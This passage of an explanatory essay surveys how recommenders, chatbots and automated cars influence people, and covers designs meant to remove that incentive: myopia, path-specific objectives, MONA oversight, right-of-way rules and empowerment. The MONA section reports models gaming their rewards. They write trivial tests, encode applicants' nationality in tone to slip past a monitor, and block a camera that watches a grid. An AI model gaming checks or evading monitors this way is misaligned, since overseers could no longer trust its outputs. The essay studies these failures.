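A single click can also do more damage than a lasting change of taste. If the headline leads to a scam, the reader may lose their savings even though their preferences haven't changed. A driver who brakes with a lorry close behind may be killed, and a pharmacist who follows a chatbot's advice to sell medication may never work in pharmacy again. Their standards haven't changed, so they or their families can say clearly that the influence was bad, but this doesn't undo the harm. By comparison, someone whose feed has given them a taste for jazz has lost very little. The conspiracy example may be misleading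 here, because Bob goes back to his old self as soon as the system stops, while a real person might have lost his friends by then.

People can't agree on whether the changed political view is harmful. Comparing the user with what they would have become without the system doesn't settle this, because it's unclear what to conclude if people would have moved left, moved right or become more polarised anyway, a question raised in the 2023 paper. The change may also have little to do with the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and sudden events among the reasons values change.

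One way to avoid the dispute is to ask how the new view came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A preference has a better claim to legitimacy if the person formed it after weighing all the information. By that standard, a change of mind after reading good arguments on both sides is legitimate, even if an algorithm chose the articles. The change is harder to call legitimate if the person's feed had quietly stopped showing one side. Many real changes will fall in between, such as when someone follows an activist the algorithm suggested and then finds the activist's arguments persuasive.

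People may also object to an AI system trying to change their views, whichever way it pushes. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted it to leave decisions to them. Others worried about bias, some complaining of a left-wing slant and others of a Western or "white male" one. People can object to the attempt itself without deciding which political views are better.

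Influence is different when people have asked for it, as when someone asks a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. A tutoring system that never changed its students' beliefs would be useless. The 2023 paper suggests that a platform could ask people in advance how they want it to affect them, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of the change. The first answer would at least predate that month's influence. But a company that makes more money when people spend more time on its platform has little reason to ask.

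## Removing influence from what the system can plan for

If people can't agree on which changes in a person are good, a designer can try to build a system that has no incentive to change anyone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) recommend this partly because designers would otherwise have to specify which preferences users should have. People remain as easy to influence as before, but the system either gains nothing by influencing them or can't take the gain into account when choosing actions.

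A car with a courtesy penalty loses points when a driver ends up worse off, so it has a reason to prevent that. By contrast, a system that is indifferent to a person's tastes has no reason to change or preserve them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) often prefer indifference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, because a system shouldn't stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

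### Paths from an action to a reward

Researchers represent incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. In a merge, two paths lead from the car's plan to its reward:

- car's plan → car's position → reward
- car's plan → driver's braking → reward

A feed also has two:

- today's posts → today's clicks → reward
- today's posts → user's tastes → later clicks → reward

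A system can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the system's action to its reward. The driver's braking and the user's tastes both lie on such paths. Cutting any arrow on the path removes the incentive. The four versions of the idea differ in which arrow they cut.

| Version | Arrow cut in the merge | Arrow cut in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that ignores the plan | Plan → braking | Posts → tastes |
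| Short horizon | None, because the driver brakes within seconds | Later clicks → reward |
| Path-specific objective | Plan → braking, if the designer protects the driver's response | Posts → tastes |
| Right-of-way rules | None, but the car may count on only a fixed amount of braking | (made for traffic) |

The arrows disappear only from the system's calculations or its training, and posts still change people's actual tastes. In the 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive, since the system optimises with a deliberately inaccurate model of what its actions cause.

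### A forecast that ignores the plan

The simplest version replaces g(a) in R(a, g(a)) with a forecast that is the same for every *a*. In the earlier merge example, cutting in was worth +5 if the driver braked and −100 if the driver held speed. If the forecast is always that the driver holds speed, cutting in is worth −100 and the car waits. Robots that predict people this way can come to a standstill in a crowd.

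The equivalent for a recommender is to learn a model of the user's tastes, freeze it, and use it to score every later recommendation. The recommender then can't raise its score by changing the user's tastes, but the frozen model can go out of date, as initial preferences do.

Both designs need a separate model of the human that an engineer can freeze. A chat assistant trained on its users' ratings has no such model, so its developer has to change the training instead.

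### Three effects of a shorter horizon

One such change is to count rewards over fewer steps. Researchers have disagreed about whether this helps. Some recommended myopic systems, while others gave examples in which a myopic system still had an incentive to influence people, or in which a longer horizon removed one. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of shortening the horizon:

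1. **Fewer kinds of influence are possible.** A system whose training counts only five steps can't carry out a ten-step plan to change someone during that training.
2. **Influence has less time to pay off.** Changing a person often means giving up some reward first. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist lost 100 points at the first step and came out ahead only from the third.
3. **Delayed costs drop out of the calculation.** If influence earns reward now and loses more later, a short horizon includes only the gain.

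They also prove a theorem about long horizons. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, the system can permanently switch them from one to the other, and nothing happens by chance. The system's reward at each step is the person's evaluation at that step. If the long-run average reward can be higher after the switch than is possible without switching, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch. For example, if switching the person loses 50 points but raises the average from 10 to 11 points per step, the system recovers the loss after 50 steps. With a smaller improvement, recovering the loss would take longer.

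The third effect works in the opposite direction, as their clickbait example shows. Suppose that a single clickbait post permanently disillusions a user with the feed, and that posts earn the following rewards:

| | Ordinary post | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| User who trusts the feed | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned user | 1 | 2 |

A myopic recommender always shows clickbait, because clickbait earns more on the next post (8 rather than 5 at first, and 2 rather than 1 once it has shown clickbait). Over ten posts it earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, whereas ten ordinary posts would earn 50. A recommender that plans two posts ahead compares clickbait now (8 + 2 = 10) with an ordinary post now and clickbait next (5 + 8 = 13). It shows the ordinary post, then plans again and makes the same choice, so it never shows the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for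 exploring longer horizons.

The longer horizon helps here because the user's disappointment eventually lowers the reward. It wouldn't help a user whose feed had led them to like angry rants, since that user would keep clicking.

### A merge takes only seconds

A short planning horizon does little to keep a car from cutting in. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. Unless a separate rule handles stopping, its planner has to look at least that far ahead to avoid hitting stopped traffic. Another driver can brake for a car cutting in within those 5 seconds, so the planner can still take that reaction into account. In the simulations of courteous cars, the selfish version cut in and made the other driver brake even though its planner looked only one second ahead.

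A planning horizon of a few seconds rules out plans that span many encounters, such as merging less often this week so that a driver will still yield next week. It therefore removes the reason to manage a driver's habits or to avoid spoiling them.

### Myopic learners that invested in the future

Even for a feed, a one-step horizon may not be enough. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they tested whether ordinary changes to the training process could reveal such incentives.

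In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, because it ignores rewards after the current step.

With ordinary training, agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each copy was still myopic, but the population often learned to cooperate, especially when it was large and the replacements were frequent. Copies that happened to cooperate had collected more reward by the time of the comparison, so the training process kept and copied them.

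A learner can also develop the habit without any such competition. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. Because the learner usually repeats its last action, it mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. It can then estimate that cooperation is as good as defection.

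The researchers also simulated a news recommender trained only to predict clicks. By design, users became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and more or less loyal depending on how much they liked it. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. A weak recommender could therefore have passed a safety check that a better one would fail.

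As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried **context swapping**, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner invests in one environment, the next learner there gets the benefit. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and a comparison after every step. The method didn't work well in the news simulation.

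A company could recreate this competition by accident. If it trains several myopic recommenders, compares their engagement after a month and keeps the best, it may select the one that changed its users in the ways that most increased engagement. This could happen even though no recommender was given a long horizon, because the company compares them over a month.

### An overseer who looks ahead

A myopic system also loses foresight that its users would want, as the clickbait example shows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose getting that foresight from an overseer, who can be a person or another model. At each step, the system maximises

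reward for this step + overseer's approval

and ignores all later rewards. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help in future, made without seeing how it turns out. In the clickbait example, an overseer who expects the loss of trust could take 4 points off the clickbait, which would then score 8 − 4 = 4 against 5 for the ordinary post.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, and that their method limits this incentive to the current step. That step includes the overseer's approval, so the system can still gain by misleading the overseer.

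They tested the method against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same feedback.

A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for each test the program passed. A second model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with the new method earned less measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

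A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model beat that limit by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for references to nationality imposed almost no penalty. With the new method, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not change its decisions.

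In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. The myopic agent with approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably.

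The systems in these experiments exploited tests, a summary and a camera, so the results are only indirect evidence about influence on people. The method should carry over to influence that takes several steps, such as first making a user more predictable and then taking advantage of that. It doesn't help when a single step is enough. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, because one flattering reply can earn a high rating. The same limit applies to a cut-in that takes a second or two, unless the overseer marks it down, in which case the approval would act as a courtesy penalty.

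The overseer must also judge steps by how good they seem in advance. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the trained model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Asking a chat assistant's users a month later whether its advice was good should expose flattery that pleased them at the time, but it likewise rewards the assistant for shaping what they think by then.

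Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' cheating. A system trained this way also won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good.

### Ignoring reward that comes through the person

A path-specific objective lets the system plan far ahead but gives it no credit for reward that arrives through a protected part of the world. In the 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues call such a part **delicate** if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political beliefs are an example. The method has four steps:

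1. The designer decides which parts of the world are delicate.
2. The designer chooses a default action, such as recommending at random.
3. A simulation estimates how the delicate parts would develop under the default.
4. The system scores each possible action as if the delicate parts had developed that way, while everything else responds to the action normally.

If a person's response is the delicate part, R(a, g(a)) becomes R(a, g(ā)), where ā is the default action.

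Their simplest example is an agent that earns more for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. That makes the short way worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

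If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a 10% chance of a random action at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then averaged 1.43 points because it took the short way after these accidents, though it had no reason to cause them. With a corrected score that subtracted 11 points for each push, it averaged 0.9 and the ordinary agent averaged −1. A driver may find similar behavior acceptable in a car, which would take a gap whenever one opened but never try to create one.

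In the merge example, though, the method defeats much of the purpose of influence-aware planning. If the driver's braking is treated as delicate and the default is to wait, the car scores cutting in as though the driver would hold speed, just as it would if its forecast ignored its own plan. The designer could instead treat only the driver's temperament as delicate and let the car plan for the driver's braking. The car could then cut in, but it would gain nothing by making the driver timid.

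Scoring a plan by a response that won't happen can also be dangerous. Suppose a driver would slow down if the car waited at the line but speed up if it moved over. Moving over would look safe if the car assumed the driver would slow down either way. A recommender that makes this kind of mistake loses some clicks, but a car could crash. A car would therefore need a realistic forecast to avoid collisions, even if it used the default forecast to judge what it gains from a plan.

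The default is also difficult to estimate. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure the reward an action would have earned if it had changed everything except the person, so the designer has to rely on a simulator or on assumptions about how people change.

### Influence that nobody aimed for

The method makes people safe only if side effects on them are unlikely to be bad, which Farquhar and colleagues call **stability**. They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the system try to influence users' loyalty, since a recommender may reasonably earn loyalty by giving good service. Three ways of estimating the default all slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

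Users' interests still drifted. Users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see, so an accurate recommender changes their interests just by showing them what they like. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The myopic recommender in the earlier simulations of taste also shifted its users' tastes, though it had no incentive to plan for that.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also consider a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalising. A recommender that is indifferent to the user's politics would still radicalise them by recommending what interests them most.

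Removing the incentive is still worthwhile, because a system that searches for ways to change people will probably change them more effectively than one that does so by accident. But developers also have to measure what happens to users, since a system can harm them without an incentive to change them.

### Right of way is given, not taken

In traffic, a designer can let the car count on other drivers but fix in advance how much it may expect of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do this with **Responsibility-Sensitive Safety**, a set of rules they developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. The rules formalise five principles:

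1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another.

Under the third principle, a car with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. It can't assume that having priority means others will get out of its way.

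The researchers considered a stricter rule, under which a car could change lanes only if everyone else could carry on undisturbed. They rejected it as too cautious for most societies, because such cars would block traffic. Their rules even let a car without priority merge in front of one that has it, if the car with priority can stop in time.

For two cars in one lane, the minimum safe gap is

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

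or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* during that time and must then brake by at least *b*, while the front car may brake by up to *B*. If a car moves over with at least this gap behind it, the driver behind becomes responsible for keeping a safe distance. If the gap is smaller, the car that is moving over has to stop moving sideways.

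Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If *b* rises to 6, the gap shrinks to about 36 metres, so cutting in 40 metres ahead of someone is acceptable rather than reckless. The value of *b* determines how hard a car may make a stranger brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because they define what every driver may assume about the others.

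They prove that if everyone follows the rules, no collisions occur. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a formal proof, built with theorem-proving software, for movement along the lane. Neither proof covers a driver who is looking at a phone and brakes too late. The rules aim to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident, but it could still be in one that someone else causes.

The rules also don't remove the incentive to influence people. A planner that obeys them can still edge over because the driver will brake, and look for drivers who brake readily, as long as each manoeuvre leaves the required gap. And because the rules compare cars in pairs, they wouldn't stop a car from cutting in on a driver with a lorry close behind, provided the car cutting in was far enough from both.

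*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the rules as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, and holds that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. A city where drivers routinely squeeze into small gaps might choose a higher *b* than other cities, so a cut-in that is legitimate there could be reckless elsewhere.

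## Helping people by preserving their options

Right-of-way rules limit what a car may do to people, but they give it no incentive to leave people alone. Some researchers propose adding one by rewarding a machine for how much a person is able to do. Their measure is **empowerment**, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to motivate artificial agents to keep control of their own surroundings. An assistive machine is instead rewarded for the control a person has.

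### Counting what a person can do

Suppose a driver can hold speed, change lane or brake, and each choice leads to a different outcome, so anyone who sees the outcome can tell which choice the driver made. Identifying one of three equally likely choices takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so the driver's empowerment is about 1.58 bits. If an automated car cuts in and rules out holding speed, two choices remain, and empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

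When every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes a person can reach. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can open four doors for someone. One door is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives no more empowerment than opening two usable doors that lead to different places.

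The general definition allows for chance:

E(s) = the maximum, over ways of choosing A, of H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the present state, A is the person's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state some steps later. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference between the two entropies is the **mutual information**, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. It is 0 on sheet ice, where a car slides the same way whatever the driver does. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define the later state by what the agent can sense, so effects the agent can't perceive don't count.

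Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what people could do, not on what they usually do. The ability to change lanes counts toward a driver's empowerment even if the driver hasn't changed lanes in ten years.

### Why a helper would leave people their options

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever else the machine is supposed to achieve:

R = R_original + c · E_human

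In the earlier merge, cutting in is worth +5 to the car, but it also removes 0.58 bits from the other driver. With c = 10, cutting in is worth 5 − 5.8 = −0.8, and the car waits. With c = 5, it is worth 5 − 2.9 = 2.1, and the car cuts in.

This rule penalises a car for reducing the driver's options. Unlike the courtesy penalty, which is based on the driver's loss, it doesn't require information about what the driver wants. The rule also rewards the car for adding options. If the car slows down and opens a gap that gives the driver a fourth option, the driver's empowerment rises from 1.58 to 2 bits.

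People seem to mind having little control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when highly empowered.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues compared this approach with one that infers the person's goal. In their simulation, blocks trapped a person on a grid. The person couldn't move the blocks, but an assistant could, though it couldn't observe the person's goal. The goal-inferring assistant kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it as the person moved. The empowerment assistant sampled 1,000 possible futures and counted the distinct states. They ran 100 trials of each method with randomly placed goals.

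| How the assistant chose | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

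The percentages show how often the person reached the goal, and the steps are averages over successful trials. When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this but took nearly twice as many steps in the centre as an assistant with a short and correct list of goals. The extra steps seem justified when the list might be wrong, but not when someone has just said where they are going.

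Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded only for the game's objectives and 50 with one that also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Computing true empowerment would have taken too long, so the bonus was based on a rough substitute, the spread of ten random flights from the current position.

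Players landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Some said the copilot gave them more stability but less use of the left and right thrusters. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can't move anywhere else after it lands.

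### Measuring control from behaviour

Counting possible futures becomes impractical in larger worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the maximum with **effective empowerment**, the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later. Their software learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's latest action and one that doesn't. It rewards the assistant with

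log [ P(later state | present state, person's action) / P(later state | present state) ]

For example, if the person's action raises the probability of a later state from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Effective empowerment also has a proven link to what people want. With a long enough horizon, its square root is at most a constant times the reward a person collects, averaged over possible goals, so high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and that every state is reachable. Real goals are rarely spread like that, and a good average doesn't protect someone with an unusual goal.

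In harder versions of the block problem, the new method clearly beat Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than moving blocks at random. In three kitchens from the simplified Overcooked game, with programs that imitated recorded players standing in for people, the new method scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random. Du and colleagues' method and one that inferred the person's reward function did about as well as the random assistant or worse, so the comparison methods were weak.

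Effective empowerment can also be misleading in a merge. Suppose a driver holds speed 90% of the time, changes lane 5% of the time and brakes 5% of the time. The driver's action carries 0.57 bits. After a car cuts in, the driver brakes half the time and changes lane half the time, so the action carries 1 bit. The driver's effective empowerment over that one step has risen, although the driver has lost the option they nearly always chose.

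### A coding assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long passage that starts well, then guess wrongly what the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues reason that typing predictable code gives a person little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the next words are hard to guess.

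The Empower method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.88. If the fourth word has a probability of 0.4, the combined probability falls to 0.35, so the assistant learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

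The training needs no ratings, so the assistant can't learn to please a rater. That removes the incentive behind the harmful advice in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

Eighteen people tried the assistant on Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with another, in random order and without knowing which was which. The other assistant was the same language model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions.

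| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for practical use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion. But by these figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model. They may have preferred Empower just because it interrupted them less and wrote about a third as much in total, whether or not it stopped at the right places. Tests with a simulated programmer provide some evidence that the stopping points matter. On 554 competition problems, one version of Empower more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative, and the alternatives included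 models limited to 10 or 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

Predictability is only a rough guide to influence. An action's unpredictability sets an upper limit on how much information it can carry about the future, but it may carry much less. A variable name may be hard to predict even if it makes no difference to what the program does, and Empower would stop for it as it would for a major design decision.

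The opposite mistake could be worse. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could automatically take actions that the person would predictably have taken. Someone who renews a subscription 99 times out of 100 is very predictable, but the hundredth time, they may have lost their job. In the coding study, people could at least reject a suggestion before it took effect.

### Options that nobody wants

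Empowerment is "a measure of possibility, not actual reward", as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts it, so bad outcomes count as much as good ones. In the first example, the figure of 1 bit left out a third outcome, the crash that would have happened if the driver had held speed after the cut-in. If the crash counts, the driver still has 1.58 bits and the cut-in has not reduced the driver's empowerment.

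Looking further ahead helps, because a crash ends the driver's choices. Suppose the driver has three options at each of two steps, and each sequence leads to a different outcome, for a total of nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits. After a cut-in, braking and changing lane each lead to three outcomes and the crash leads to one, for a total of seven, or 2.81 bits. Cutting in now lowers the car's score, but only by 0.36 bits, even though it turns one of the driver's three choices into a crash.

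Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this problem has no upper limit: an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer any amount of useless control to a little that matters. Suppose it can give a driver either a choice of eight dashboard lighting colours or a choice between two exits. The lighting provides 3 bits of empowerment and the exits provide 1, so the assistant chooses the lighting.

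They compare empowerment with a measure called individual power, which scores a person's chances of attaining each goal on a list:

log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

C₁ is the probability that the person would attain the first goal if they tried, and so on. A larger exponent ζ gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. If the list contains the two exits, a driver who can reach only one of them scores log₂ 1 = 0, however many lights there are, and a driver who can reach both scores log₂ 2 = 1. In randomly generated environments, the compared scores were correlated but gave the same best state only about half the time.

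The better measure loses part of empowerment's appeal because somebody has to list the person's possible goals, though the assistant still doesn't need to know which of them the person has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself, and they warn that an assistant rewarded for attainment could try to influence which goals are on the list.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues note that a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, and that nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. The hovering spacecraft is a smaller example of the same failure. Du and colleagues propose hybrids that use empowerment only until the person's goal becomes clear. Such a hybrid would again make errors in inferring goals, though less often.

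Empowerment also doesn't measure persuasion. When a recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he could still read everything he could read before. A system that maximised his empowerment would have had no reason to convert him, but also no reason to avoid it. The pharmacist whose chatbot encouraged her to sell medication was likewise free to refuse. Her options would shrink only after she lost her job, so an assistant would have to predict that far ahead to take the loss into account.

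### What the helper still has to know

An assistant that doesn't infer goals must still know what a person can do. Du and colleagues' assistant assumed that the person could move to any free space next to them. If a car assumes that the driver behind can either brake or change lane after a cut-in, it counts two options, or 1 bit. But a driver who is too nervous to change lane at speed has only one option, or 0 bits. A wrong model of what people can do can therefore mislead the car, just as a wrong model of what they will do can.

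Effective empowerment needs less of a model, but the assistant has to observe people's actions, which Myers and colleagues list as a main limitation. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score by doing so. With its sign changed, the method works just as well to minimise a person's control, and they suggest somebody could use this against political opponents.

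### Two drivers and one gap

Most of these experiments involve one machine and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) add a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grids in which a user and a bystander each moved towards their own goals while an assistant helped only the user. A bystander counted as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

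| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. An assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimates already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Giving the assistant more power therefore didn't always increase the harm to the bystander.

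The percentages measure how often bystanders lost control, not how much they lost, and what counts as a loss depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so would not have helped the user. The bystander is disempowered compared with having an assistant that moves boxes at random, which might free the bystander by luck, but is no worse off than with no assistant at all.

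The same conflict arises in a merge. Suppose a driver-assistance system is helping a driver in the right-hand lane who is stuck behind a lorry and can only hold their speed or brake. If the system cuts in on a driver in the left-hand lane, its own driver gains an option and the other driver loses one.

| | Driver it serves | Other driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System waits | 2 options, 1 bit | 3 options, 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
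| System cuts in | 3 options, 1.58 bits | 2 options, 1 bit | 2.58 bits |

A system that counts only its own driver's options cuts in. A system that adds up both drivers' options, measured in bits, scores cutting in and waiting equally, and it waits if the other driver's options get any extra weight.

Now suppose a barrier keeps the other driver from changing lane. That driver has two options before the cut-in and one after it, so waiting totals 2 bits and cutting in totals 1.58. The system waits, because the logarithm makes an option count for more when a driver has few. This seems a reasonable way to share a road, except that it doesn't account for how much either driver needs the gap.

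Yang and colleagues tried a joint objective, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. They found no correct way to weight the two people. With several bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each could do, which would be hard for a car on a crowded motorway.

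### Human agency as a written rule

A company can also write this aim down and train a model to follow it. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of its five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

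The usual count of people's options ignores whether they know about them. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A driver who can hold speed, brake or change lane but hasn't noticed that the next lane is free has 1.58 bits of objective empowerment and 1 bit of subjective empowerment. Telling the driver about the lane doesn't change the objective figure, but it is the kind of help the Model Spec describes. Rewarding an assistant for subjective empowerment would be risky, because the assistant could raise the score by giving people false beliefs about what they can do.

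The Model Spec also differs from empowerment maximisation on irreversible choices. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, the user can still send the email, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment might keep delaying it, because waiting keeps both options open and sending can't be undone.

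Written instructions can distinguish a useful exit from a coloured light without listing every goal, but someone has to judge whether a reply follows them. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiments, a judge with written instructions still passed many replies that hid an error. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Mowshowitz says the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases.

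Conflicts between a user and a bystander are among the difficult cases. The Model Spec's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. But the update also made controlling side effects a principle users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets that change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already tell the model to do.
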